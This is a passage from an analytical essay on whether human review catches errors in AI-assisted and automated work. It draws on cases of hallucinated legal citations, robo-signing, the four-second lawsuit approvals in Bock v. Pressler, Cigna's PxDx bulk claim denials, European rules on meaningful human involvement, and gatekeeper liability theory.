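Courts have also accepted invented citations and produced false material of their own. Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia order that sided with a party who appeared to rely on fake AI-generated cases. It seems to have been the first known ruling of this kind. The trial judge missed the error, but an appeals panel caught it and set the order aside.

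In 2025, two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings that had come from their own staff. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

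In a letter that Senator Grassley published in October 2025, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy. Like Wingate's order, the opinion had gone out without the usual review. That review might have caught the errors, but nothing prevented staff from releasing a draft before it was done.

False citations in a court decision can also make later checks harder. A reviewer who searches for an invented case may find its name in a real decision and take that as evidence that the case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal database Lexis was adding a notice to decisions that refer to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". This helps only if the reviewer opens the decision and reads the notice.

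### Consulting and academic publishing

A consulting report usually has no opposing party to check it. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report examined a system for penalising welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations, such as looking for work. The report cited academic publications that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a judge. Deloitte's review did not remove these errors before the department published the report.

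Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors. The report credited a constitutional law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, which seemed to be outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed, but readers could not have used the false references to check whether the evidence supported them.

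Academic papers do get independent review before publication, usually from several researchers in the same field. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites evidence that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Reviewers mainly judge a paper's methods and claims, and many probably do not look up its references. Even independent experts can therefore miss a fault that nobody is assigned to check.

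Requiring at least two suspicious references makes it less likely that a typing error explains the result, but it also excludes papers with only one. The figure is a share of accepted papers, so it roughly indicates how common these references are in published work. The rate at which reviewers catch invented references remains unknown, because the figure does not count the papers they rejected for that reason or the references that authors corrected during review.

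### What the record cannot show

Charlotin's database says even less about how often review works. An invented citation in a lawyer's draft can have three outcomes:

| The lawyer's check | The opponent's or court's check | Appears in the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Catches it | Not needed | No |
| Misses it | Catches it | Usually, if the court discusses it in a decision |
| Misses it | Misses it | No |

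The database thus leaves out fake cases that a lawyer deleted before filing and fakes that nobody ever noticed, because neither leaves a public record. The recorded cases show that the lawyer's check can fail, but not what share of fakes it catches.

Naito's model of review explains why even a change in the number of recorded cases is hard to interpret. If *V* is the number of documents, *p* the share that contain an error and *d* the chance that someone detects it, then:

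errors detected = *V* × *p* × *d*

errors missed = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

Even if every detected error reached Charlotin's database, the 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026 could mean that opponents and courts caught 80% of 470 faulty filings and missed 94, or that they caught 10% of 3,760 and missed 3,384. Similarly, the 19% fall since the first quarter could reflect fewer faulty filings or less successful checking. Better models are a plausible explanation for the fall, but the count alone cannot confirm it. Judges may also have become less likely to write about an error that no longer seems unusual.

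*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 recorded US cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher because some errors go unnoticed. The 40 million also include many cases in which nobody used AI or cited any precedents, so the rate doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain errors or how often human review fails.

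Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered". He may be right about the courts as a whole, but a low count does not mean that reviewers are good at catching errors. Few fakes would also reach the database if lawyers rarely used AI for citations, if the tools rarely invented cases, or if opponents rarely looked them up. To separate these explanations, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings and find out which filings had involved AI. To measure what share of fakes lawyers catch themselves, the researchers would also need the drafts from before review.

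The record is also uneven across countries and types of error. Charlotin says that his coverage of the United States is stronger because its court records are easier to obtain, so a country with few entries does not necessarily have few errors. Inventing a case is easier to prove than misstating a ruling. In the January version of the database, 47 of the 50 most recent entries included fabricated material. Seventeen included misrepresented material, and 16 of those also included fabricated material. This suggests that courts often discover misrepresentations only after an invented case has made them suspicious.

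A closer check can reveal more errors than the court found. In *Withers*, the judge identified two invented cases in one of the plaintiff's briefs. Ridgeway then checked every citation in the plaintiff's filings and found a false quotation, several misstatements of the law and another use of one of the invented cases. In a Kansas case, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's software found at least two, along with several misrepresentations.

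The mix of errors may be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. If AI tools invent fewer cases but continue to misstate real ones, the number of recorded incidents could fall faster than the number of errors.

Some of the errors may not have come from AI. Lawyers made false citations before ChatGPT, and most entries in the database are based on an inference about AI use. In one case against Google, the court accepted that a lawyer had cited a nonexistent criminal case because Bloomberg Law had reported it. This matters less for a study of review, since someone should have caught the false citations whatever their origin.

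The database contains almost no missed precedents, because it collects false content. A brief written entirely by AI would not qualify if it cited only real cases and quoted them accurately but overlooked the precedent that would have won the case.

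## Review in name only

Mark McClinton's signature was on the city's briefs in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, but he did not know his co-counsel was filing them, so he could not have caught the invented cases in them, however obvious. His signature is an example of nominal review, a recorded approval given without an examination that could have changed the result.

Even reviewers who open the files and look for faults can miss some, as the law students did in the Los Angeles experiment on default judgments. A checklist or a better tool may help such reviewers, but it will do little for people who sign without looking, because they may lack the time to look, the authority to refuse or any reason to bother.

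An approval can involve real review for one purpose but not for another. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Lunsford's scan of the facts and headings might have caught a wrong fact, but not a false citation. It therefore makes sense to judge an approval by what the signature leads other people to believe.

### Tests an outsider can apply

Records and job conditions can tell a court, regulator or client a good deal about whether a review was real, even though they cannot see what the reviewer was thinking. Time per item is usually the easiest to establish, because software logs when someone opens and closes a file. If a proper check takes six minutes and the reviewer spent 40 seconds, the reviewer did not do a proper check. A long time proves less, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Averages can also mislead when a reviewer passes most items in seconds and spends ten minutes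 on each of the few that look odd.

The reviewer also needs access to the material that would reveal a fault, and the competence to recognize it. Someone who sees only an AI-written summary can correct its grammar but not check it against the file. A clerk can confirm a debtor's address, but deciding whether another state's law bars the claim takes legal training.

Almost every reviewer formally has the power to refuse, so an outsider has to ask what happens to those who use it. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe the case of Debby Day, who worked for the American health insurer Cigna for nearly 15 years. She found the wrong name, body part or disease in files that nurses had prepared. One file named a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction avoided an almost certain denial.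 She says she was free to correct such errors, but that her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal, which denied her the time needed to find them.

The last test, how often the reviewer changes anything, is the hardest to interpret. If *r* is the share of items with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then:

share rejected = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

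On one day in 2011, a New Jersey lawyer rejected 10 of 673 draft lawsuits, or 1.5%. Even if all ten rejections were right, that figure fits very different situations:

| Faulty drafts among the 673 | Detection rate | Rejected | Faulty drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |

A reviewer who rarely changes an AI tool's output may be carefully checking very good work or approving bad work with little scrutiny. To find out which, someone independent has to re-examine a random sample of the approved items. If all the items in a sample of 60 are sound, the true share of faulty approvals is probably below 5%.

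A high rate of changes does not prove that review is good either. The Los Angeles students apparently overruled around 40 correct recommendations, and a reviewer who has to show some changes can meet that requirement by rewording a sentence.

### Robo-signing

Nominal review became a national scandal in the United States in 2010, before lawyers used chatbots. In many states, a lender needs a court order to take a borrower's home and supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who claims to know the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute in a full-time job. He admitted that he had not read the affidavits through or signed them in front of a notary, although the documents stated that he had.

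Journalists called the practice robo-signing. GMAC and other large lenders suspended many foreclosures that autumn while they checked their paperwork. In February 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement also covered other abuses.

Most of the foreclosures were probably justified. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 companies and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, though a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead. The affidavits were still false, because the signers swore to knowledge they did not have. The harm fell mainly on the few homeowners whose files contained a mistake that a reader would have noticed, and nobody could know in advance which files those were.

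### Four seconds for a lawsuit

American debt collection cases come closer to defining real review. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans collectors from misleading debtors, and courts have applied this to lawyers who lend their names to work they have not examined. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency sent about a million letters a year for one publisher, each with a copy of a lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the form letter and the computer procedure but had not looked at any debtor's file. An appeals court found the letters misleading because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the debtor's case. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer did look at each account, for a few seconds. Another appeals court considered this only a "veneer" of compliance.

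*Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2014) extended the rule from letters to lawsuits. Midland Funding had bought Bock's credit card debt, and the law firm Pressler and Pressler sued him for about $8,100. Software and non-lawyers prepared the complaint. They checked whether Bock was dead or bankrupt, whether his address was valid and whether the time limit for suing had passed, then filled in a standard form.

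Ralph Gulko was the only lawyer involved. One of his screens showed the draft complaint and the other a summary of the data, with any warnings from earlier checks. If the two matched and he saw no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day. On the day he approved Bock's, he reviewed 673 and rejected the ten mentioned above. The firm's records show that Bock's file was open for four seconds.

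The firm argued that consumer debts are simple, that its forms and computers were reliable, and that nothing in the complaint was false. Judge Kevin McNulty accepted that a firm may automate its paperwork. But he found that the complaint misled Bock by implying that a lawyer had looked into the case. Under his test, a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has:

1. drafted it or carefully reviewed it, and
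2. made a reasonable inquiry, enough to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim.

McNulty set no minimum time for review. He wrote that four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had learned the relevant facts in some other way. But neither Gulko nor anyone else at the firm had seen Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement that supposedly transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint began by claiming that Midland owned the debt. Even if Gulko had compared his two screens for ten minutes, he could not have known whether Midland had the right to sue, so his lack of access to the documents was at least as serious a problem as the speed of his review.

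In an earlier and stricter decision, *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), the judge held that the lawyer should have read the credit card agreement and the client's own file, and that a colleague's review was no substitute. McNulty preferred a general rule that later courts could develop case by case. That rule suits different kinds of debt, but it gives a firm little guidance on how many complaints one lawyer can sign in a day.

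Pressler appealed. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) reports that two federal consumer protection agencies supported Bock's position, arguing that filing a complaint implies to the debtor that a lawyer has reviewed the allegations. The appeals court did not decide that question. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in *Spokeo v. Robins* that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury and cannot sue over a procedural violation alone. In July 2016 the appeals court set aside the judgment for Bock and sent the case back for McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered a concrete injury.

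McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, decided that Bock had suffered an injury, because the ban on misleading debtors protects a substantive right. He restored the judgment, with damages of $1,000, the most the Act allows an individual who has not proved actual loss. That is a weak deterrent for a firm that approved 663 complaints in one day. The dispute over injury also shows why nominal review is hard to challenge in court. Bock had settled Midland's claim for $3,000, and nobody proved that a careful lawyer would have declined to sue him.

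### Bulk denials at Cigna

Health insurers in many American states must have a doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. For some common tests and treatments, Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, who can sign the denial.

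In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had used the PxDx system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign a batch of 50 denials. Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the denials.

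The system saved money only if review was cheap. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Company officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a full review of each file could have cost.

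Cigna replied that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and that the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it processed. It said that medical directors reviewed the mismatches, that a physician could resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that most patients faced no extra cost. Cigna (2023) also objected to calling the software AI or an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

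Some of this defence is reasonable. Comparing two codes with a published policy takes much less time than reading a medical history, and PxDx only determined who paid for care the patient had already received. But the 94% figure covers claims the software paid without a doctor, so it isn't evidence of what doctors did with the rest. Whether the software counts as AI also doesn't affect how well they reviewed those claims.

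Nick van Terheyden's claim shows what the codes could miss. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by Dopke. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found it justified. If ProPublica's account is right, Dopke's review was nominal. The second doctor's letter cited van Terheyden's records, so that doctor probably did review the claim but made the wrong decision.

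Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals would not show that the denials were sound.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in the case now called *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx kept this promise because doctors used the system to deny the claims. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let a claim proceed under a California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals, noting that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on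 a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

In that ruling, the judge assumed that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had never had their claims go through PxDx.

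The dispute over the 1.2 seconds is unresolved. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and its witnesses were testifying for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The two sides proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action, and the court had set a trial for November 2027.

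### How European law defines real review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output.

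Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, say that human involvement has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't set a minimum time for review or say how often reviewers must change decisions. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court applied the same idea to the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court regarded their involvement as little more than symbolic.

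In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

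The judgment closes a gap, since otherwise neither company would have been responsible for the automated part. But like any test based on how often people depart from a machine's output, it makes careful review hard to tell from no review. A loan officer who studies every application and agrees with the scores will follow them about as often as one who never reads the applications.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of a person, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also makes solely automated decisions easier to use. Unless they involve sensitive data such as health records, companies can generally make them if they tell the person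 and offer a way to contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A British company therefore has less reason to pretend that an employee reviewed a decision, although it must still provide a person to intervene when someone objects.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

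Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can observe whether a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether that person could catch an error. He also describes draft European Commission guidelines under which adding a reviewer who cannot overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until they apply, their enforcement will provide no evidence of how regulators distinguish real oversight from review in name only.

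### Three hundred claims in a day

Suppose a debt collection firm uses an AI system to draft lawsuits, and one lawyer approves or rejects 300 of them in an eight-hour day. Checking each one properly takes six minutes, because she has to open the credit agreement, confirm who owns the debt, and recalculate the balance and the time limit. Checking all 300 would take 30 hours, so even without a break she could properly check only 80 that day.

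An experienced lawyer may reject any of the 300 drafts she reviews, but her firm expects her to finish them all by evening. According to the firm's log, she spent ten minutes on each of the 15 drafts that the software flagged as unusual, opened their documents and rejected six. She spent 20 seconds on each of the other 285 and approved them all without opening any of their documents.

Her review of the 15 flagged drafts passes every test. She was also competent to review the other 285 and had access to the documents, but she did not consult them, and the firm's target left her too little time. Her overall rejection rate of 2% does not show this difference.

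Her approval of all 285 drafts is suspicious only if the software makes mistakes fairly often. A reviewer who caught 90% of faulty drafts would still approve all 285 about 8% of the time if 1% of them were faulty, and about 95% of the time if only one in 4,940 were.

An independent lawyer therefore checks a random 60 of the 285, which takes six hours, and finds three that the firm should not have filed. That suggests about 14 of the 285 were faulty, though the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from three to 40. If all six rejections were right and the nine flagged drafts the firm approved were sound, the firm caught six of about 20 faulty drafts, or about 30%, and the software had flagged all six.

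Under McNulty's test, her signature would probably be misleading on all 285 claims, including the roughly 270 sound ones, because she made no inquiry into any of them. The EU AI Act's oversight duties would probably not apply even if the firm were in Europe, because its justice-system category covers tools used by or for courts, not a private firm's drafting software. To check every claim properly, the firm would have to assign four lawyers for most of the day or file no more than 80 claims.

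## Whether review stops a user who intends harm

A lawyer who approves 285 lawsuits without opening the files may simply be short of time. But if her firm knows that some of the claims are unfounded, extra time will not help much, because the firm does not want her to reject them. The argument that human review prevents such misuse has five premises:

1. A qualified person reviews every output before anyone acts on it.
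2. That person is not the wrongdoer and does not share the wrongdoer's aim.
3. The harm is visible in the output.
4. The reviewer can refuse to approve the output and has a reason to.
5. The user cannot go round the reviewer.

Catching honest errors takes less, since a careful lawyer wants to find the mistakes in her own draft. For people who intend harm, the premises hold to very different degrees:

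| User | Qualified reviewer? | Different aim? | Harm visible? | Can refuse, with reason to? | No way round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole practitioner who knowingly cites fake cases | Yes | No | Yes | Has no reason to | No |
| Dishonest junior lawyer under an honest partner | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Debt buyer filing thousands of unfounded claims | Often in name only | Partly | Rarely | Has little reason to | No |
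| Organisation that wants its reviewers to approve | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only at a personal cost | No |
| Dishonest litigant without a lawyer | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |

A user who intends harm can also choose errors that the reviewer is bad at catching. Suppose a partner catches 95% of invented cases, 60% of misstated rulings and 10% of missing precedents. If an AI tool makes equal numbers of each error, she catches 55% overall. A junior lawyer who knows her habits and wants to mislead the court will leave out a precedent, which the partner will catch only 10% of the time. Detection rates for ordinary errors may therefore overstate how much misuse a reviewer would catch. Many people who misuse AI are less skilful, though, and a nonexistent case is one of the easiest errors to find.

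### Lawyers who review their own filings

Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, defended the company Affable Avenue in *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in a New York federal court. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that he filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations on three occasions. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain why she should not sanction him, he cited more false authority in his response, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. He also argued that "only" 14 of his 60 cases were hallucinations. While waiting for the hearing, he submitted a proposed brief with another nonexistent case. In February 2026 Failla entered judgment against his client.

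Feldman was qualified to review these documents and could have refused to file any of them, but no colleague checked them before they went to the court. This is common, since about half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample of AI cases were solo practices.

It is less clear that Feldman meant to deceive anyone. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes Failla's finding that he "knew, or consciously avoided learning" that the cases he cited were not valid law. A lawyer who cites a case knowing it is fake intends to mislead the court. One who suspects that a case is fake and deliberately avoids finding out is guilty of conscious avoidance, which courts often treat much like knowledge. A merely reckless lawyer knows that AI tools invent cases but files without checking. Failla found that Feldman acted in bad faith but did not decide which of the first two states of mind he had.

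In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers' later conduct is better evidence of dishonesty than the original citations to fake cases, which began as an error. When Peter LoDuca asked for more time to produce the missing cases, he lied to the court that he was on vacation. His colleague Steven Schwartz was the one away. Judge Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca questioned the cases or after he ordered them to produce copies, but they "doubled down" for weeks.

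Repetition alone does not prove intent either. In *OShea v Novak* (2025), a judge dismissed a case whose lawyer had used false AI-generated authority in eight related lawsuits. A lawyer might do that out of contempt for the court or because he drafted all eight carelessly. The evidence of intent is stronger in the dispute over the pet dog, where the appeals court found that the lawyer had submitted fictitious citations "knowingly and repeatedly".

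### A dishonest junior and an honest partner

The argument for review is strongest when an honest partner checks a dishonest junior lawyer's work. If the junior cites a fake case, the partner can discover that with an ordinary search, even if she doesn't suspect dishonesty. She can then refuse to sign, and she has a reason to, because signing could put her own licence at risk.

The partner is much less likely to notice a binding precedent that the junior found and left out, or a client document that he never showed her. If she asks whether he searched for contrary cases, he can lie. She would have to repeat part of the research to catch him, and few partners do that when they trust a colleague.

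The junior might also bypass her review altogether. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, one lawyer added another's electronic signature to briefs he had not read. She apparently did so out of habit, but a junior with access to a partner's filing account could do the same on purpose.

### Gatekeepers

Legal scholars have a general theory about people in the partner's position. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither began nor mainly profit from, but could have prevented by withholding their cooperation. For example, a company with false accounts may be unable to sell shares unless an accountant certifies the accounts. The accountant earns only a fee from the fraud and could lose a career over it, so a threat that would not deter the company's managers may still deter the accountant.

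Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing this duty:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers.
2. Gatekeepers do not have enough private incentive to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

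Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people, such as honest clients who have to pay for extra checks. He distinguished between bouncers, who turn away customers on simple grounds; chaperones, who watch a client closely over a long relationship; and whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. A clerk who rejects a filing because it cites a nonexistent case is a bouncer, while a partner who supervises a lawsuit throughout is a chaperone and is more likely to notice a missing document.

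The requirement that gatekeepers work whatever the alternatives is hard to meet in law, because a client can change lawyers. If each law firm independently has a chance *q* of refusing an unfounded claim, then:

chance that at least one of *n* firms accepts it = 1 − *q*ⁿ

Even if each firm independently refuses 80% of the time, a client who approaches five firms has a 67% chance of finding one that accepts, and a client who approaches ten has an 89% chance. Real refusals are not independent, because every firm may reject an obviously false claim and a new lawyer may ask why the last one left. But a client who can keep asking needs only one lawyer who is dishonest, careless or short of money.

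Gatekeepers may also decide that approval is more profitable than refusal. Partnoy argues in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* that they won't always protect their reputations, because a rational gatekeeper weighs the short-term gain from a false certification against the long-term loss if people find out. A law firm that earns most of its income from one debt buyer could lose that income at once by refusing the buyer's claims, but might never be penalised for approving them.

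Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, thinks the problem goes beyond deliberate calculation. Auditors are supposed to be independent of the companies they audit, and American rules make audit partners rotate so that they do not grow too close to a client. Lawyers, however, have a duty to promote their client's ends. Drawing on psychological research, Laby argues that this lack of independence biases lawyers' judgment without their noticing, and that independent gatekeepers are therefore better at the job. If he is right, a lawyer who would never knowingly help a fraud may still sincerely conclude that a client's doubtful claim is good enough to file.

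Adding more gatekeepers does not necessarily stop a user who intends harm. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that several gatekeepers on one transaction can leave gaps between them, and each may care more about escaping liability than about preventing the wrong. He examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity. Gatekeepers would find it harder to evade this duty by not looking, because it begins with suspicion. But Tuch points out that broad immunity would give them less reason to keep investigating after they report. If the immunity were narrow, reporting could leave them worse off, because it would prove that they had seen warning signs. He suggests that gatekeepers on the same transaction pool what they know. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality would make either idea harder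 to apply to legal work.

### An organisation that wants approvals

An employer has more control over a reviewer than a client has over a law firm. It pays the reviewer's salary, sets the workload and decides who reviews what. Debby Day, the doctor at Cigna, could spot the nurses' mistakes when she had time to look, but says her bosses pressed her to work faster. An employer can get bad decisions approved by rewarding speed and giving the difficult files to whoever objects least, so it rarely has to order anyone to approve them.

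Day's account does not show that Cigna meant to deny valid claims. The company might have wanted lower costs and been indifferent to the resulting errors. The result for the patient is the same, but an indifferent company may change its practices when shown the errors, while one that knowingly profits from them has a reason to hide them.

Hiring outside reviewers can help, but an organisation may also hire them to protect itself. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira object to giving corporate wrongdoers leniency for relying on outside experts. They argue that a company should get this leniency only if the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least if outsiders can see the experts' work. Otherwise, the company has good reason to choose an expert who is unlikely to object.

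### Thousands of well-formed claims

Debt collection combines several of these weaknesses. The lawyer who signs the complaint depends on the debt buyer for work, and the complaint can be perfectly drafted even if the buyer does not own the debt. Only the loan documents would reveal that problem, as they did in Bock's case against Pressler and Pressler, and the firm's lawyer had never seen them.

Debt buyers have been filing more lawsuits. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that a single debt buyer, LVNV Funding, brought 23% of the 2025 debt cases in the four states that had figures, and that its yearly filings there had grown almost fivefold since 2019. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) notes that other types of civil case did not rise in the same way, despite similar economic conditions.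 Neither finding shows that the extra claims were unfounded or that AI drafted them.

AI could make such filing cheaper. The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) quotes Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom, who says technology has lowered the cost of each additional case and made smaller debts worth pursuing. The National Center for State Courts' *GenAI Revolutionizing Court Filings* cites the writer Keith Porcaro's worry that debt collectors will use generative AI to file small claims in bulk and win most of them by default, including claims with errors. He warns that faulty claims could then lead to money being taken from debtors' wages or bank accounts.

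The effect of cheaper drafting depends on the other costs and on how many claims the court rejects:

expected profit = balance × chance of judgment × share collected − cost of filing

Suppose that 6% of defendants respond and win, that the court rejects 20% of the remaining unfounded claims, and that the debt buyer collects 30% of what it is awarded. An unfounded claim for $1,000 then brings in about $226 on average. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, put the federal filing fee at $405, about double the median fee in state courts, so filing in a state court costs roughly $200. The buyer loses money if preparing the claim costs another $50, but makes about $20 if software cuts that to $5. Six minutes of careful review by a lawyer paid $150 an hour would take $15 of that profit. These figures leave out what the buyer paid for the debt and any fees it recovers from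 the debtor.

Because the margin is thin, independent review also doesn't have to be very good to discourage such claims. In this example, filing becomes unprofitable if the court catches 30% of the unfounded claims instead of 20%. For a $2,000 claim, however, the court would have to catch about 64%, and the Los Angeles court may well catch fewer. Worledge and colleagues found that it had granted every default request in their sample, although about 4% of the cases they audited had defects that should have prevented judgment.

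### Litigants without a lawyer

A self-represented litigant has no professional reviewer and no licence to lose. In New York, everyone who files in court certifies the filing by signing it, but Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. A dishonest litigant who can judge it has no reason to leave out a false claim, so the opponent and the court are the first real check.

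There is some evidence that the courts' workload has grown. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the motions, responses and orders recorded in each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries from self-represented cases in their first 180 days was 158% above the average before capable AI models. In National Mortgage News' *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, a defence lawyer says that suspected AI-drafted suits by borrowers facing foreclosure began to rise in 2024. He represents the companies that those borrowers sue, and he can only infer that the borrowers used AI.

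Most complaints with signs of AI drafting do not look like the work of serial litigants. In *The New Pro Se*, 79.4% of them came from people who had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the other complaints. The likely AI complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.40 for the rest. Courts still dismissed more of them, 61.1% compared with 53.6%. A dismissed complaint may be a sincere attempt by someone who misunderstood the law, so the higher dismissal rate is not evidence of abuse.

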